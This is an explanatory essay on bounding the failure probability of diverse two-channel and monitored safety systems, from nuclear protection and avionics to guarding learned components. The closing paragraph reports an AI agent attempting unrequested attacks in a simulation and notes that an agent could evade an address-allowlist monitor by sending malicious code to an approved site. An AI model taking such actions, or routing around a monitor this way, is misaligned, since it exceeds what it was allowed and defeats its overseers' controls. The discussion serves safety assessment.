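At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, assessors also had to approve a component that nobody could claim was near-perfect. The plant's software protection system, whose pfd requirement was relaxed to 10⁻³, has about 100,000 lines of code because it tests its own hardware and manages its spare components as well as shutting down the reactor. The simpler, hardwired system beside it doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor alone, so the protection fails only if both fail on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this a *one-out-of-two system* with two *channels*.

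The failure probabilities of the two channels can be multiplied only if the channels fail independently, meaning that a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely. If the channels are independent, 10⁻³ for the software and 10⁻⁴ for the hardwired system give the 10⁻⁷ required of the plant's protection as a whole.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in 1984. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly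 tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those cases. The table shows four pairs of programs, with one program in each pair from each university.

| Programs | Failures of each | Expected joint failures if independent | Observed joint failures |
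|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 25 | 2,297 and 97 | 0.2 | 94 |
| 6 and 14 | 1,149 and 1,368 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 20 failed whenever program 8 did. Adding program 20 as a second channel would therefore have left the pfd at 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousand times the product of the two programs' pfds. Programs 3 and 24 never failed together, so a second version can also help a great deal. An assessor cannot know in advance which kind of pair the developers have produced.

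Some programs failed together because their programmers had made the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other tasks. Some supporters of *N-version programming*, the practice of running several versions and taking a vote, criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. But versions written by one model could easily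 share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at extreme reliability levels, where the assumption matters most. If two programs each have a pfd of 10⁻⁴, showing that they fail together no more than once in 10⁸ demands takes about 460 million tests without a joint failure, as many as testing the pair directly would take.

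### Demands that are hard for both

Programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that a program from a typical team has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each program then has an average pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³.

If 1% of demands are hard, and two programs each fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 and never fail on other demands, each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. Even if the programs fail independently on any given hard demand, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two pfds gives 10⁻⁶, which is a hundred times too low, because a failure of one program is evidence that the demand was hard, and that makes a failure of the other more likely.

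In general, the pair's pfd is the product of the two pfds plus the *covariance* of the difficulties, which measures how far demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other. In the example, the covariance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of the pair's pfd. Assessors of a real system can seldom estimate it.

### Multiplying by the probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using the simpler channel's probability of imperfection instead of its pfd. Channel A is complex and has a pfd of pA. Channel B is so simple that it may be fault-free, and pB is its probability of imperfection. There are four possible cases on a random demand.

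| | B is fault-free | B is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | The system may fail |

Only one case is dangerous. To be conservative, Littlewood and Rushby assume that a faulty B fails every time A does. Hence

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is faulty) = pA × pB.

The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B is faulty because the demand that arrives affects whether A fails but not whether B is faulty, which was settled when B's developers finished it. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) compare this to drawing one ball from an urn of demands and another from an urn of programs that B's developers might have written, where the first draw has no influence on the second.

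With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. This bound holds even if some demands are hard for both channels, because the derivation already assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

The assessor must not replace B's probability of imperfection with its pfd. If B's probability of imperfection is 10⁻² and a faulty B would fail on one demand in 1,000, B's overall pfd is 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by pA = 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁸, but the assessor would again be assuming that a faulty B fails independently of A.

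The same reasoning applies to a system's whole lifetime. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor that makes two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. With a pfd of 10⁻³, channel A has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in those 100 demands. The chance that the system ever fails is therefore at most 9.5% × 10⁻², or about one in 1,050.

### Doubts that the channels share

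The bound assumes that the assessor knows pA and pB. In practice, both are uncertain, and doubts about them tend to be correlated. If channel A fails a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, in which case B is suspect too.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the requirements are poor. In that case pA is 10⁻² and pB is 0.5. Otherwise they are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ for pA and 0.059 for pB, and their product is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging:

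0.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² + 0.1 × 10⁻² × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁴.

This is about eight times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which both channels are poor.

Littlewood and Rushby propose collecting all such shared doubts in one number, C. They assume that if the shared problem exists, both channels fail on every demand. P*A and P*B are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels if it doesn't exist. The bound becomes

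P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P*A × P*B.

The top row of the table is their own example.

| Shared doubt C | A's pfd | B's probability of imperfection | Product | Bound for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the second row, the shared doubt is ten times the product, so making B a hundred times less likely to be faulty lowers the bound by only 9%. Reducing C to 10⁻⁷ lowers it by 90%.

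Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could plausibly put the chance of a genuine common cause as low as 10⁻⁷. They recommend setting C to 10⁻⁵ anyway, so that it also covers any remaining correlation between the assessor's beliefs. British nuclear guidance recommends the same figure as a limit on claims about common causes. With C at that limit, no pair of channels could reach the 10⁻⁷ required at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether this is a reason to distrust such extreme requirements or a sign that their method is too crude to assess them.

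The safety monitor from earlier sections had a 91% probability of being fault-free. If it serves as channel B beside a complex system with a pfd of 10⁻³, multiplying that pfd by the monitor's 9% probability of having a fault gives 9 × 10⁻⁵. Adding C, at 10⁻⁵, gives a bound of 10⁻⁴, without requiring very strong confidence in either channel.

That result holds only if the reasons for doubting the monitor don't also apply to channel A. Of the nine percentage points of doubt about the monitor, one was for wrong requirements. If both channels take their requirements from the same document, that 1% belongs in C, and the bound rises to about 1%. Nuclear engineers reduce this kind of risk by having the channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure.

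### Later refinements

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to combine the two claims without assuming anything about how the doubts are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

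If the assessor has no other beliefs, the expected pfd could still be about 5%, far above 10⁻⁸. In the worst case, the 5% doubt about A falls entirely within the 10% doubt about B, and both channels are then useless.

Zhao and colleagues relaxed the claim about B from fault-free to quasi-fault-free, with a pfd of at most ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not even quasi-fault-free, the bound becomes

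P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The new term is ε rather than ε × pA, because B's few failures might fall on exactly the demands that defeat A.

An ε small enough for B alone may therefore be far too large to support a claim about the pair. For the reactor with 100 lifetime demands, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives 99% confidence that B never fails. But with pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the bound on the system's pfd is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the figure for a possibly fault-free B. An ε of 10⁻⁷ would bring the bound back to about 10⁻⁵.

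Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined what happens when assessors update these beliefs with operating experience. Some earlier methods recorded only whether the whole system failed. They counted a demand as a success if B failed but A kept the plant safe, even though B's failure disproves the claim that B is fault-free. Popov shows that ignoring the separate channels can give a more optimistic prediction than including them, even when neither channel has failed.

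Recording each channel's results separately creates a different problem. If A fails on a demand that B handles correctly, that one success proves, under the derivation's assumption that a faulty B fails whenever A does, that B is fault-free and the system perfect. The assumption was conservative before the plant started, but it is now far too optimistic. According to Popov, it is certain to stay conservative only while neither channel fails. After a channel failure, the assessor needs a new model of how often a faulty B would fail when A does.

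### Monitors that act without need

In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can shut down the reactor on its own, even when no shutdown is needed. Adding channel B therefore makes needless shutdowns more frequent, unless B is also free of faults that cause them.

Aircraft can't simply stop, so their designers often use a *monitored architecture*. An operational channel does all the work, and a simple monitor raises an alarm when that channel violates a safety property. Another system then takes over. For missed violations, Littlewood and Rushby derive the bound

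rate of missed violations ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1,

where F_A is the rate at which the operational channel violates the property, P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation, and M₁ covers shared parts such as sensors. For needless alarms, the bound is

rate of needless alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2,

where P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes needless alarms, F_B2 is how often it would then raise them, and M₂ again covers shared parts.

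For example, suppose the operational channel violates the property once in 100,000 hours, P_B1 is 10⁻³ and M₁ is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rate of missed violations is then at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If P_B2 is also 10⁻³ and a faulty monitor would raise a needless alarm once in 1,000 hours, the bound on needless alarms is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ignoring M₂. That is about 90 times the bound on missed violations, so the monitor is worth having only if a needless alarm does much less harm than a missed violation.

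A monitor's false alarm can cause serious harm. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. A monitor checked whether the data on one of the aircraft's links was physically plausible, and it treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor flagged the link as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

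This monitor worked as its designers intended, so proving it correct would not have helped. They had chosen a property that was a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess separately how reliably the property matches the danger. It matches in some situations and not in others, so the match has a failure rate and cannot count towards the monitor's probability of being fault-free.

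Attempts to suppress needless alarms can also make a monitor ineffective. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was monitoring fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still computing the right pump commands, though it could not send them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. This property belongs in the aircraft's safety case, and monitoring it would have revealed the problem much earlier.

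### Guarding a learned component

The bound for missed violations uses only the operational channel's failure rate, so that channel can be a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In their example, a learned system flies an unmanned aircraft, which is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

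Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learned pilot would leave the airspace on one flight in 100. The monitor has a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³, and shared parts such as the steering add a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight. The aircraft then leaves the airspace on at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of its flights. Testing the learned pilot alone would take about 420,000 flights without a violation to support that figure at 99% confidence, compared with about 460 to support one in 100.

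An assessor who gives the learned pilot no credit would set its failure rate to 1. The bound would then be about 10⁻³ and would depend almost entirely on the conventional monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby call this position the *dependability perspective*. They describe a range of positions from it to the *trustworthiness perspective*, which relies on assurance of the learned component itself, and they favour the dependability end.

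Bloomfield and Rushby's main reason is that assurance beyond what testing can provide has to rest on understanding how a component works. Engineers have that understanding of a simple monitor but not of a network trained on examples. A monitor also has an easier job, because it only has to check that the safety property holds in the current situation, while a proof about the network would have to cover every situation. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) urges assessors to concentrate on "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

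### What the monitor can observe

The airspace example works because a conventional instrument can measure the aircraft's position. A self-driving car's monitor can use ordinary physics to check whether the car could stop in time, but it usually needs learned perception to locate the pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection themselves and accept that such monitors also need evidence of trustworthiness. They report that in the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, the car misclassified the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact. A monitor that relied on the same classification would have made its calculations for the wrong type of object.

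Giving the monitor its own neural network brings back the problem of joint failures. Suppose the car and the monitor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the monitor also misses half of the pedestrians the car misses, perhaps because both networks learned from similar daytime images, the pair misses one in 2,000. Multiplying their miss rates would give one in a million. Nobody can claim that the monitor's network is fault-free, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't apply.

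Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to limit the trust placed in learned perception, including diverse sensors and narrowly defined operating conditions. They also propose layers of monitors, in which a simpler monitor checks any monitor that uses learned perception, and the last is entirely conventional. A car's final monitor might only check whether something solid is ahead, which radar can often detect without identifying the object, but the car would also brake more often for harmless objects.

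Better software can't remove that trade-off. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states formally that a monitor must make the same decision in any two situations that look the same to it. To be safe, it may give permission only if every situation that fits its observations is acceptable. Suppose the camera at the level crossing gives the same picture in fog whether or not someone is on the track. A safe monitor with only that camera has to stop every train in fog, which means 1% of trains at the original site and 10% in the valley. A better proof of the monitor could not reduce the needless stops, but adding a radar could.

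The same limit applies to monitors for language-model agents. A program can block connections to any address outside an approved list without using a learned model. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attempted an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs. If the program has a 99% probability of being fault-free, the chance that a run ends in a successful attack is at most 0.3%, provided every attack has to use an unapproved address. But an agent could also submit malicious code to an approved site. To catch that, the monitor would have to judge what the code does.
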